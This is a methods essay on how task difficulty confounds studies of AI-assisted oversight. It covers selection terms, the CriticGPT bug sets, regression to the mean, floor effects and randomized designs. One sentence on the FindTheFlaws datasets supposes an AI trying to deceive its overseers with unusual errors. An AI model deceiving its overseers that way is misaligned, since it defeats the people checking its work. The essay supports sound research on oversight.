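# Task difficulty confounds in studies of AI-assisted oversight

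## What assisted and unassisted comparisons measure

Overseeing an AI system means judging whether its outputs or actions are correct and safe. People do this when they rate answers that a developer will train on, check an AI's factual claims, or read the log of what an AI agent did on a computer. As AI systems improve, their outputs get longer and more specialized, and a person working alone misses more. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work reliably even when it is too hard for them to check unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set the target as supervision that still works after models have passed roughly human-level performance. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest just checking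 many outputs.

Many of these methods give the human judge help from an AI, such as a critique, evidence, arguments or a suggested verdict. For example, a reviewer checking an AI-written answer to a medical question for flaws could read it alone or alongside a second AI's list of suspected errors. Jain and colleagues tested a similar task, in which paid raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Some raters did their own research online. Others also got the output of a fact-checking AI, which in some versions contained only search results and quotations from web pages and in others included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence.

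Uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by access to AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word is a misnomer, since some studies find no improvement. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, reports that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

The "caused by" part of the definition is hard to establish. Reviewers with critiques may catch more flaws because the critiques helped, or because the answers that came with critiques had more obvious flaws. A difficulty confound is a difference in difficulty between assisted and unassisted tasks that is mistaken for an effect of assistance.

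### Two outcomes for one task

A single task is one reviewer checking one flawed answer on one occasion. Y1 is the outcome if she has the critique and Y0 is the outcome if she doesn't, with 1 for a flaw caught and 0 for a flaw missed. The effect of assistance on this task is Y1 − Y0. It is 0 if she would catch the flaw either way, 1 if she would catch it only with the critique, and −1 if a bad critique would make her drop a correct suspicion.

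Only one of the two outcomes happens. If A = 1 when she has assistance and A = 0 when she doesn't, the recorded outcome is Y = A × Y1 + (1 − A) × Y0. Seeing both outcomes would take "parallel universes", in the phrase of *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a methods guide for nutrition research.

Oversight studies can hold an answer's difficulty fixed by giving the same AI-written answer to two reviewers, one with a critique and one without, but the reviewers themselves may differ. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, with at least three judgements per item without AI and at least three under each of two kinds of assistance. It still describes its comparison as observational, because each condition was recruited separately and there is no record of random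 assignment. On one dataset of 640 action plans, some of them unsafe, 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgements (roughly 175 each), while 43 people supplied those for one of the assisted conditions. If those 11 happened to be unusually careful, assistance will look worse on that dataset than it is. Showing the same answer to the same reviewer twice doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewer remembers it.

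### Splitting the observed difference

Researchers therefore compare averages. With E[...] for "the average of" and the upright bar for "among", the difference between the two groups splits in two:

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = E[Y1 − Y0 | A=1] + (E[Y0 | A=1] − E[Y0 | A=0])

The observed outcome is Y1 for assisted tasks and Y0 for unassisted tasks, so the left side equals E[Y1 | A=1] − E[Y0 | A=0]. Subtracting and adding E[Y0 | A=1], then regrouping, gives the right side.

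The first term on the right is the average effect of assistance on the tasks that got it, which is what the study is meant to estimate. The second is the selection term, which is how well people would have done on the assisted tasks without help, minus how well they did on the unassisted ones. Selection is any process other than chance that decides which tasks or people get assistance, or which appear in the data. If the assisted tasks were easier, the selection term is positive and makes assistance look more effective than it was. E[Y0 | A=1], the average unassisted performance on the assisted tasks, is never observed, so the data give the left side of the equation but not how it divides between the two terms.

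An invented example shows how large the second term can get. Reviewers check 1,000 flawed outputs, 500 easy and 500 hard. Without assistance, they catch 80% of the easy flaws and 30% of the hard ones. Assistance raises both rates by 10 percentage points, to 90% and 40%. Reviewers get assistance on half of the outputs, and only the choice of which half varies.

| Outputs that get assistance | Caught, assisted | Caught, unassisted | Apparent effect | Real effect | Selection |
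|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy, 100 hard | 80% | 40% | +40 | +10 | +30 |
| 250 easy, 250 hard | 65% | 55% | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 200 easy, 300 hard | 60% | 60% | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| 100 easy, 400 hard | 50% | 70% | −20 | +10 | −30 |

In the top row, the assisted reviewers catch 360 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, or 80% of 500. The unassisted reviewers get 100 easy flaws and 400 hard ones, and catch 80 and 120 of them, or 40%. Without help, reviewers would have caught 70% of the flaws in the assisted group's set and 40% in the other, so the difference in difficulty accounts for 30 of the 40 points between the groups. When the assignment is reversed, as in the bottom row, the same useful critiques seem to lower the catch rate.

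The third row is the most worrying in practice. A 40/60 split between easy and hard tasks can easily go unnoticed, unlike an 80/20 split, and it is enough to erase the entire measured benefit. A larger study would not help, because a million outputs in the same proportions would give the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error.

In the example, every task gains the same 10 points. When gains vary, the question "does assistance help?" has more than one right answer. Scott Cunningham works through such a case in *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*. Ten cancer patients can have surgery or chemotherapy, and a perfect doctor, who knows how long each patient would live under either treatment, gives each the better one. Surgery adds an average of 4.4 years for the five who get it, but would add only 0.6 across all ten. Yet the surgery patients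 live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4, so surgery looks slightly harmful. This is because the surgery patients would have lived 4.8 years less on chemotherapy than the chemotherapy patients did, and 4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4.

Cunningham needs a third term to relate the same −0.4 to the average effect for all ten patients, which is 0.6. This term is 3.8 years and accounts for the treated patients gaining more than the rest would have, so 0.6 − 4.8 + 3.8 is again −0.4. The same distinction applies to oversight studies, and researchers should state whether they are estimating the effect of critiques on the answers for which reviewers wanted them or the effect of attaching a critique to every answer.

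### Hard for people, hard for the AI

In the table, "hard" means that an unaided reviewer is likely to miss the flaw. The items on which the assisting AI's critique or verdict is likely to be wrong may be different. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rated 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and the majority vote of unaided people was correct on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the AI's accuracy was 27 points lower, at 60.5%, and the people's was 9 points lower, at 71.3%.

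Shi and colleagues found a similar mismatch across eight datasets. Panels of unaided people and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had similar accuracy, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but only the panels were right on 12.7% of all items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%.

Difficulty for people and difficulty for the AI affect different parts of the equation. Y0 is the outcome without AI, so difficulty for the AI can affect the selection term only to the extent that it overlaps with difficulty for people. It directly changes the effect of assistance, because a wrong suggestion can lead a rater to miss an error they would have caught. When raters in the same study saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, panel accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unaided panels. On the questions Sonnet got right, the assisted panels did 7.3 points better. The two groups were different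 people and weren't randomly assigned, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, a general difference in ability between the groups should not put the assisted panels 16 points behind on one kind of question and 7 ahead on the other. Deference, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it right, fits the pattern much better.

A set of tasks whose difficulty is well balanced for people can still give a misleading estimate of how much AI assistance helps if the AI fails on unusually many or unusually few of them.

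### How the confound gets in

Reviewers often choose when to use AI assistance. A reviewer who opens the critique only when she is stuck uses it on the hard answers, and her results will resemble the bottom row of the table. If a colleague uses it to get through routine answers quickly and judges the unusual ones himself, his results will look more like the top row. Radiologists in a large German mammography study made this kind of choice for each scan. An analyst who doesn't know why people used the tool can't tell even whether the comparison overstates or understates its benefit.

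Other set-ups use routing, a rule that sends some items to people and leaves others to the AI, usually based on the AI's confidence. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and used human ratings for the rest, which were the 280 sentences above. On these low-confidence sentences, raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations scored 73.3%, and a newly recruited group without assistance scored 69.3%, so assistance raised scores by 4 points. Individual raters working alone had scored 75.1% on the full set. Comparing the assisted raters with them would wrongly suggest that assistance lowered scores by about 2 points, because the two groups rated different sets of sentences.

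Comparisons can also leave out some tasks and people. In METR's late-2025 experiment, developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Sometimes researchers exclude participants. Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five participants on each of their two question sets because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. This was sound because the experiment needed people who lacked knowledge the model could supply. But as the researchers acknowledge, it also removed the people with the least to gain, so the measured gain applies only to those who remained.

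Software can also lose data selectively. One dataset used by Shi and colleagues asked for four true-or-false judgements per question, and their program for reading the answers discarded 25.8% of the unassisted responses over formatting. It discarded only 0.08% of the responses from one assisted interface, which restricted what people could enter. This difference alone produced most of the method's apparent advantage on the dataset until the team fixed the program. Elsewhere, they found that leftover early data had favoured the unassisted side by giving it about seven votes per question, against three for the assisted sides. If each voter is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven is right 71% of the time.

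Researchers can also tilt the result earlier, when they pick the tasks. Shi and colleagues admitted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, reasonably, because people can't add much where the AI is almost always right. But this makes AI errors more common in the study than in ordinary work, which gives assistance more chances to mislead. The mix of subjects also affects the result. Showing raters three candidate answers was associated with a gain of over 30 points on 120 questions about bias and a loss of 26.3 points on 300 factual ones. The overall average went from 62.5% to 61.7%, and it would have been different with other proportions of questions. All of this can happen even when the assisted and unassisted tasks are the same. The selection term can be zero while the first term is an accurate average over an unrepresentative set of tasks.

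### What randomization does

Randomization means deciding by chance which tasks or people get assistance. If a coin toss decides which answers come with a critique, the assignment is unrelated to how hard each answer is. On average, reviewers would therefore do equally well on both groups without critiques, which means E[Y0 | A=1] = E[Y0 | A=0] and the second term of the equation vanishes. This works even if nobody has measured difficulty or thought of it. The same holds for anything else settled before the toss, such as how tired the reviewer is. Because the assisted answers are a random sample of the whole pool, the first term becomes, on average, the effect across all tasks in the study.

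Randomization balances task difficulty on average over many repetitions, but a study happens only once. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright stress that randomization does not make the groups equal in everything except the treatment and does not guarantee a precise estimate. In the invented example, if chance picks 500 of the 1,000 outputs for assistance, the number of easy ones among them will typically be within about 8 of 250, and a difference of 8 shifts the comparison by about 1.6 points. The 400-to-100 split in the top row would almost never occur. With only 20 outputs, 10 of them assisted, the task mix alone typically shifts the comparison by over 11 points, which is more than the real effect.

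Bowman and colleagues had participants answer one random sample of 100 questions with the model's help and a separate sample without it. Chance differences between the samples would be largest if every question were either certain to be answered correctly or certain to be missed. Even then, two samples of 100 would typically differ by only about 7 points. The reported gains were 18 points on exam questions and 28 on timed reading comprehension, so chance differences in the questions drawn are a poor explanation for either.

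Random assignment cannot fix some problems with these comparisons. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running one, and much of what they heard concerned what "assisted" and "unassisted" mean. A control group with web search provides a different comparison from a control group with no tools. Control participants may secretly use a chatbot, which is far easier to get than a trial drug. The provider may also update the model during the study, so that early and late participants in the "assisted" group receive different assistance.

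What people learn under one condition can carry over into the other. Bowman's participants did all their assisted questions first, so anything they learned would have raised their unassisted scores and made the gain from assistance look smaller. Random assignment also covers only the tasks that enter it, so it can't correct for a reviewer who leaves an answer out of the study because she might have to check it alone. If she drops an answer after learning that she must check it without help, she partly undoes the randomization.

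## Choosing the tasks and grading their difficulty

A study starts with choosing the tasks and grading their difficulty. The grades are useful even when researchers assign assistance at random. If there are few tasks, they can randomize the easy and hard ones separately so that neither group gets most of the hard tasks by chance. They can also use the grades to test whether assistance helps on hard tasks, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for. Outsiders can use the grades to check a study that didn't randomize.

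### Ways to grade a task

The most direct method is to have people attempt the tasks without AI and count how many fail. These people should have about the same training as the eventual reviewers and should take no further part in the study. A precise estimate takes many people. If half of all reviewers would miss a particular flaw, the failure rate among five of them will typically be off by 22 percentage points, and among twenty by 11. Exam boards can get much more precise estimates. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students in field tests, which brings the typical error below 3 points. A study with five raters per item can sort its items into only two or three broad bands.

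Experts can instead estimate how long a competent person would need without AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used human completion time as a proxy for difficulty. Time is a good measure for work that nearly everyone finishes eventually, because failure rates would all be close to zero and would barely distinguish the tasks. For oversight, experts have to estimate checking time, because a program that took a day to write may take ten minutes to check, or the reverse. A long task can also be tedious rather than difficult. METR also made sure that people had completed every task at least once, which is a sensible way to remove impossible tasks but also excludes any task that everyone who tried it failed.

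Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRIDGE* that human time annotations are costly and noisy. One dataset they used has 500 real software problems sorted into only four time brackets, the lowest being under 15 minutes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was a poor substitute for the annotators. When it estimated the times from task descriptions, it put 36% of the problems in the right bracket and overestimated the time for all 194 problems in the lowest one.

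Raw failure rates mix up the task with the people who tried it. If three careful raters happen to get one item and three careless ones get another, the first item will look easier. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate both things at once. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each person has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty β on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

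A person whose ability (θ) equals the item's difficulty (β) has a 50% chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. Software finds the values of θ and β that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers, so a correct answer from someone who gets nearly everything right is only weak evidence that the item is easy. Liu and colleagues use a common extension that multiplies (θ − β) by a third number, a, which represents how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. At a = 0, everyone has a 50% chance, so answers to the item provide no information about ability.

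Item response models need many answers, which are cheaper to collect from AI models than from people, but it is doubtful that AI models can stand in for people. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,000 AI models on each of six question sets. The resulting difficulties had little or no relation to most human measures, such as school grade or question length, though those measures are only rough proxies for how often people fail. Li and colleagues used difficulty levels from tests on real students and still found a weak match. They had more than 20 models rate how hard each question would be, and the correlation between the models' ranking and the ranking from the student tests averaged 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Difficulty calculated from the models' own right and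 wrong answers matched the student results even less.

Liu and colleagues found much better agreement on software tasks, where difficulty calculated from AI models' successes and failures accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human completion time. Much of the difference probably arises because these tasks take from about a second to many hours, and almost any sensible measure can distinguish a one-second task from a ten-hour one. The items in an oversight study are usually much more alike, so the agreement among them could be far weaker.

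An AI's confidence can help decide which items to send to people, but as a grade it measures difficulty for the AI at best. It did this fairly well in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, but the difficulty ratings that Li and colleagues collected from a model were barely better than chance at predicting which questions that model would get wrong. Instead of relying on confidence, a researcher who has an answer key can run the assistant several times on every item before the study and count its errors. Each item then has one grade for people and another for the AI. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* finds items on which people and chatbots differ systematically, using a method that exam designers use to detect bias between demographic groups.

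### Why the grade has to come before the study

Data that the study produces anyway, such as the minutes each reviewer spent, are a poor measure of difficulty because assistance changes them. Suppose again that reviewers catch 80% of easy flaws and 30% of hard ones, and that assistance adds 10 percentage points to each rate. Suppose also that easy outputs take 10 minutes to check and hard ones take 20, and that assistance halves both times. An analyst who tries to hold difficulty fixed by using only outputs that took 10 minutes will compare hard outputs checked with assistance (40% caught) with easy outputs checked without it (80% caught). Assistance will then appear to lower the catch rate by 40 points, even though it raises the rate by 10 points for both easy and hard flaws.

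Accuracy recorded during the study is an even worse measure of difficulty. If the analyst groups outputs by how often reviewers judged them correctly, and then compares assisted with unassisted outputs within each group, the difference in accuracy will be close to zero whatever effect the assistance has.

Item response models run into the same problem in another form. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, use one to separate people's ability alone from their ability with an AI, while controlling for task difficulty. The simplest model of this kind rearranges the Rasch formula and adds a term for assistance:

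log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β + τA

Here A is 1 with assistance and 0 without, and τ is the effect of assistance. If each item appears only with assistance or only without it, raising both τ and the difficulty β of every assisted item by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. No amount of data can then distinguish helpful assistance on hard items from useless assistance on easy ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by having at least some items appear in both conditions, or by estimating β from unaided people who did the tasks beforehand.

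### CriticGPT and its two sets of bugs

A researcher's choice of tasks can raise or lower the measured benefit of AI assistance. One example is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which built on a critique experiment the company ran in 2022. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a now-outdated model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code written by ChatGPT. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes to review one piece of code. Contractors with assistance started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could delete, edit or add comments.

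One of the study's two sets of faulty code, the "human detected" bugs, came from ordinary ChatGPT training data, where a contractor had already given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The set therefore contains only bugs that a person working alone has found. Unaided reviewers already do well on such bugs, so assistance can add less than it could across all of ChatGPT's mistakes. This choice makes the measured benefit too small, provided the critic can find at least some of the bugs that people overlook.

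For the "human inserted" bugs, OpenAI paid contractors to edit subtle errors into ChatGPT's code. The contractors had access to an AI critic and were asked to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three tries. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the research team and the critics. Bugs that are harder for people raise the measured benefit of assistance, because they lower the unaided baseline and leave more room for improvement. If the bugs are also harder for the AI, though, more of its critiques miss the point, which reduces the measured benefit.

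The second effect can be sizeable. A bug passes the screen if the critic misses it at least once in three tries, so if the critic finds it with probability p on each independent try, it passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time passes in 27% of cases, and one that it finds 20% of the time passes in 99%. Starting from equal numbers of bugs that the critic finds 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the screen lowers the critic's average success rate from 53% to 41%. The choice of screening critic also matters. Contractors worked against ChatGPT for part of the project and an early CriticGPT for another part. Bugs included because ChatGPT missed them will make ChatGPT look worse than it is, and a later critic look better by comparison.

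McAleese and colleagues confirmed that the sets of detected and inserted bugs differ. Contractors working alone wrote comprehensive critiques more often for the detected bugs, and the inserted bugs were more severe. Another of their results is a reason for caution about grading bugs by AI confidence. They trained separate models to judge whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

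OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is a preference rate, not the share of bugs caught. Contractors saw several critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them, and preferred the assisted critique to the unassisted one in 60.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure comes from the detected bugs, which tend to be easy for people.

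Both critiques concern the same code, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the result, but differences between contractors might. The assisted and unassisted contractors came from one pool, and none of them rated their own critiques. However, McAleese and colleagues do not report how they decided who got help on which task, or whether any of the assignment was random. If the more diligent contractors got help more often, their diligence accounts for some of the 10 points above an even split.

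A side experiment used tasks that were hard for both people and the AI. The team collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. People's accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, which left plenty of room for assistance to help. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

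### The 24% and the 6%

The same paper reports a much larger difference between reviews with and without critiques. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This fourfold difference doesn't measure how much critiques help reviewers find serious problems, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had identified a problem.

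But the two percentages have different denominators. The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic had flagged, and the 6% is a share of all "flawless" answers, flagged or not. Suppose that second reviewers working alone would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, and that the critic flags 250 of the 1,000, including all 60. Reviewers who got those 250 answers without the critiques would still mark down 60 of them, which is 24%. The gap between 6% and 24% can therefore appear even if the critiques have no effect on the reviewers.

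McAleese and colleagues do not report what share of the answers the critic flagged, although this share matters a lot. The table assumes that the flagged answers include every problem that unaided reviewers would find.

| Share of answers flagged | Unaided reviewers would find a problem in | Effect of critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% of flagged answers | 0 points |
| 50% | 12% | 12 points |
| 75% | 8% | 16 points |
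| 100% | 6% | 18 points |

A real critic would overlook some of the problems, which would lower the middle column and raise the last one. But if the critic flagged fewer than a quarter of the answers, the critiques could have made reviewers worse. OpenAI did not measure how often unaided reviewers would have found a problem in the flagged answers, which is the same average that appears in the selection term. It could have done so by hiding the critique from a random half of the reviewers who got flagged answers.

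The researchers used the figures to show that the critic finds errors, including in non-code tasks, and not to estimate its effect on reviewers. The figures do support that use. Even if the critiques had no effect on anyone's judgement, a reviewer with time for 100 answers would find about 24 serious problems among flagged answers and 6 among answers picked at random. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the "flawless" data, but the 24% applies only to flagged answers. If the critic flagged a quarter of the data, the correct figure would be 6%.

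### Choosing tasks that people failed

Even without help, the second reviewers found serious problems in 6% of the answers that had previously been judged free of them. Reviewers have lapses, and their standards differ, so a set of answers chosen because one reviewer found nothing wrong will include some that another reviewer would fault. This is an example of regression to the mean. When scores depend partly on luck, items chosen for an extreme score tend to get a less extreme one the next time.

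The effect can be very large when a researcher selects tasks because unaided people failed them. Suppose a researcher gives each of 1,000 questions to one unaided person. People are right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. The researcher keeps the 400 questions that were answered wrong, 100 from the easier half and 300 from the harder, so the recorded unaided score is 0%. If new people try the same questions without help, they will get 80 of the easier ones and 120 of the harder ones right, which is 50%. An assisted group that scores 55% has therefore gained 5 points from assistance, but a researcher who compared that score with the recorded 0% would attribute all 55 points to assistance.

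Using more raters reduces the share of easier questions in the set but doesn't solve the problem. If three people try each question and the researcher keeps only the ones all three get wrong, about 4 easier and 108 harder questions remain. New people will still get about 41% of these right.

Selecting hard tasks this way is fine, but reusing the selection scores as the unaided baseline introduces an error. A new unaided group that works on the selected tasks alongside the assisted group gives a baseline without this error. The size of the error depends on how much luck affected the selection scores. Bowman and colleagues excluded two high scorers who were 27 and 40 points ahead of the other participants. On 100 questions, luck typically moves such a score by only 3 or 4 points, so regression to the mean can explain very little of those gaps.

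AI systems' scores also regress to the mean. A bug that a critic missed once in three tries is often one it usually finds. If researchers later test the same critic on bugs they included because of such a miss, it will seem to have improved.

### Floors and ceilings

A set of very hard tasks can also hide a real benefit, because there is little difference to measure if nearly everybody fails with or without AI. The same is true if nearly everybody succeeds. Under the Rasch model, assistance that doubles a person's odds of success raises a 50% chance to 67%, but it raises a 5% chance only to about 10% and a 95% chance only to 97%.

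*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a floor effect in a large randomized trial. The trial tested whether AI improved novices' laboratory work, where the outcome is easier to verify than in most oversight studies. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Five people (6.6%) without AI and four (5.2%) with it completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome.

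The researchers chose the number of participants expecting completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With a baseline of 6.6%, doubling the odds of success would have meant a completion rate of about 12% in the AI group, or nine or ten people. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The result shows that far fewer than 40% of novices completed the core tasks with AI, but it leaves open whether AI doubled the odds of success or had no effect.

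One of the three tasks, growing cells, fell in the middle of the scale, with completion rates of 55.3% without AI and 68.8% with it. Even this comparison is not clean, because participants could choose which tasks to work on, and some tasks opened only after success on an earlier one. Hong and colleagues therefore caution that results for single tasks mix the effect of AI with the effects of task difficulty, timing and which participants reached the task.

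Expert advice and pilot tests had both suggested that novices would find the work easier than they did. In an account for METR, a co-author describes novices' baseline ability as a major point of disagreement before the trial. Experts may misjudge what is hard for people unlike themselves, which is a good reason to grade tasks by testing them on enough people similar to the intended participants, even when this is slow. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies.

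In many oversight studies, reviewers have to call each answer either correct or flawed, so they can get about half of them right by guessing. Reviewers who know the right verdict on 40% of answers and guess the rest will score 70%. If assistance lets them know the verdict on another 10%, their score rises to only 75%, which is half of the real gain. Asking reviewers to point out the error makes guessing much less useful, but grading their responses then requires someone who knows where the error is.

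### Datasets with errors marked by experts

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides this kind of answer key. Its five datasets contain questions with long worked solutions, in subjects including medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts have checked which solutions are correct and, for most of the flawed ones, where or what the error is. The largest dataset, on programming, has 1,266 items that the annotators considered reliable, and the mathematics one has 190.

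A study that uses a set like this doesn't depend on which errors an earlier reviewer happened to notice, as the CriticGPT study did with its detected bugs. Researchers can also check whether a reviewer who rejects a solution has found the real error. Finding the error is a separate skill, at least for AI models. On the science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

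The datasets mostly lack a grade of difficulty for people. An expert's mark shows where an error is, but not how often an unaided reviewer would miss it. The human baseline for the medical questions is a single clinician. There is no human baseline for mathematics and science, where the substitute is an AI model that had the correct and flawed solutions side by side. Researchers who use these datasets still have to recruit unaided people to grade the difficulty of the tasks.

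Many of the errors are also artificial, like the bugs inserted in the CriticGPT study. Experts wrote some, and AI models produced others on request. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trying to deceive its overseers might make different errors. The medical set is an exception, because AI models made all of its errors on their own.

Experts don't always agree on what the error is. One part of the programming set consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a piece of code for the wrong reasons, and there the expert baseline matched the recorded error only 26.4% of the time. Some items that look very hard may instead be ambiguous, and no assistance will help a reviewer find an error that other experts would dispute. If such items collect in the hardest band, they will lower the scores there and make assistance look useless on the tasks where it matters most.

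Scores on the easier parts of the collection are close to the maximum of 1. Experts scored 0.984 at telling correct programs from flawed ones, and the best AI model scored 0.981, so assistance can add almost nothing. On the medical questions, the best model scored 0.937 and the clinician 0.548, so a person has a lot of room to improve. But reviewers have few wrong suggestions to catch when the assistant is nearly always right. The models date from 2025, and with a stronger one, reviewers could score very well just by agreeing with it. A weaker assistant would make more mistakes, but the results would then apply to an AI that few people still use.

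## Randomizing who or what gets assistance

Once researchers have a graded set of tasks, they have to assign AI assistance at random. They can randomize by task, by person, by each combination of person and task, or by team. Any of these brings the selection term to zero on average, but the choice of unit determines what an unlucky assignment can distort, how the benefits of assistance can carry over into unassisted work, and how much data the study needs.

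### Tasks, people, pairs or teams

Suppose 20 reviewers split 200 flawed AI-written answers, ten each, and without help they again catch 80% of the flaws in the easy half and 30% in the hard half.

A researcher who randomizes tasks randomly chooses five of each reviewer's ten answers to come with a critique. A careful reviewer then raises the scores in both conditions equally. But each answer appears in only one condition, so a slightly uneven mix of easy and hard flaws will typically shift the comparison by about 3.5 percentage points. Reviewers can also learn from the critiques what sort of flaw to look for, which helps them with the other five answers and makes the critiques look less useful than they are. If reviewers put less effort into the answers without critiques, the comparison will overstate how useful the critiques are.

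Suppose a researcher randomly assigns ten reviewers to receive critiques throughout and another ten to receive none. All 20 can check the same answers, so difficulty is identical for both groups, but the groups may differ in skill. If individual catch rates typically lie about 10 points from the average, the average catch rates of two random groups of ten will typically differ by about 4.5 points, however many answers each person checks. Reviewers can no longer carry lessons from their own assisted work into their unassisted work, but those without critiques can still ask a colleague in the other group or use a chatbot.

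*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of this general kind, on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Every programmer had to write the same JavaScript web server as quickly as possible, so none had an easier task than another.

People also react to the prospect of random assignment. In METR's late-2025 experiment, some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and METR has considered randomizing developers instead of tasks. That would reduce the holding back, but developers who dislike working without AI would risk having to do so for the whole study, and more might refuse to join. METR also expects this design to have less power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real effect.

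Randomizing answer-reviewer pairs guards against chance imbalances in both answers and reviewers. Several reviewers check each answer, and the researcher randomly chooses which of them get a critique of it. In a simple version, half the reviewers get critiques on the odd-numbered answers and the other half on the even-numbered ones. Every answer is then checked both with and without a critique, every reviewer works under both conditions, and nobody sees an answer twice. Reviewers can still carry lessons from one answer to the next, as they can when the researcher randomizes tasks. The design also requires at least two people to do each task, which is fine for checking answers but impossible for work that only needs doing once, such as fixing a bug in a live project.

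If colleagues regularly share tips and tools, the researcher may have to randomize whole teams or sites. This keeps most of the sharing within teams, but it reduces the effective sample size, because a team whose members resemble each other counts as little more than one observation. With six teams, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that get assistance. Even a result in which every assisted team outperforms every unassisted team would occur one time in 20 if assistance had no effect.

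### Blocking on difficulty

Blocking means making a separate random draw within each group of similar tasks. If a study has ten easy tasks and ten hard ones, the researcher can draw five of each for assistance, so an uneven mix of easy and hard tasks can't skew the comparison. Tasks within each group still differ in difficulty, but narrower groups reduce those differences. At the extreme, the researcher ranks the tasks by difficulty, pairs each with its neighbor, and tosses a coin to decide which task in each pair gets assistance.

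A study with separate difficulty grades for people and for the AI can block on both. This keeps the assisted group from getting, by chance, an unusual share of the answers on which the AI's critiques are wrong. Poor grades do little harm here. Even if they are pure noise, the assignment is still random, and the researcher has only wasted some effort.

Blocking requires enough tasks to be available when assignments are drawn. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), which reports METR's trial of coding tools, used blocks for 25 early tasks, then switched to a simulated coin toss for each task because the developers' task lists were too short. Small blocks can also make assignments predictable. If two of every four tasks get assistance and two of the first three already have it, anyone who knows the block size can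 tell that the fourth will not get it, and can choose which task to submit accordingly. Participants should therefore commit to a task before they can work out its assignment.

### Crossover designs and the order of conditions

In a crossover design, each person works under one condition and then the other. This removes differences in ability between the two conditions, but people change over time. They get faster with practice, get tired, and notice things about the material.

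Let τ be the effect of assistance and π the change between the two periods that would have happened anyway. Assisted minus unassisted performance is τ + π for people who work without AI first and τ − π for people who work with it first, so the average of the two differences is τ. If everyone works in the same order, no amount of data can separate τ from π.

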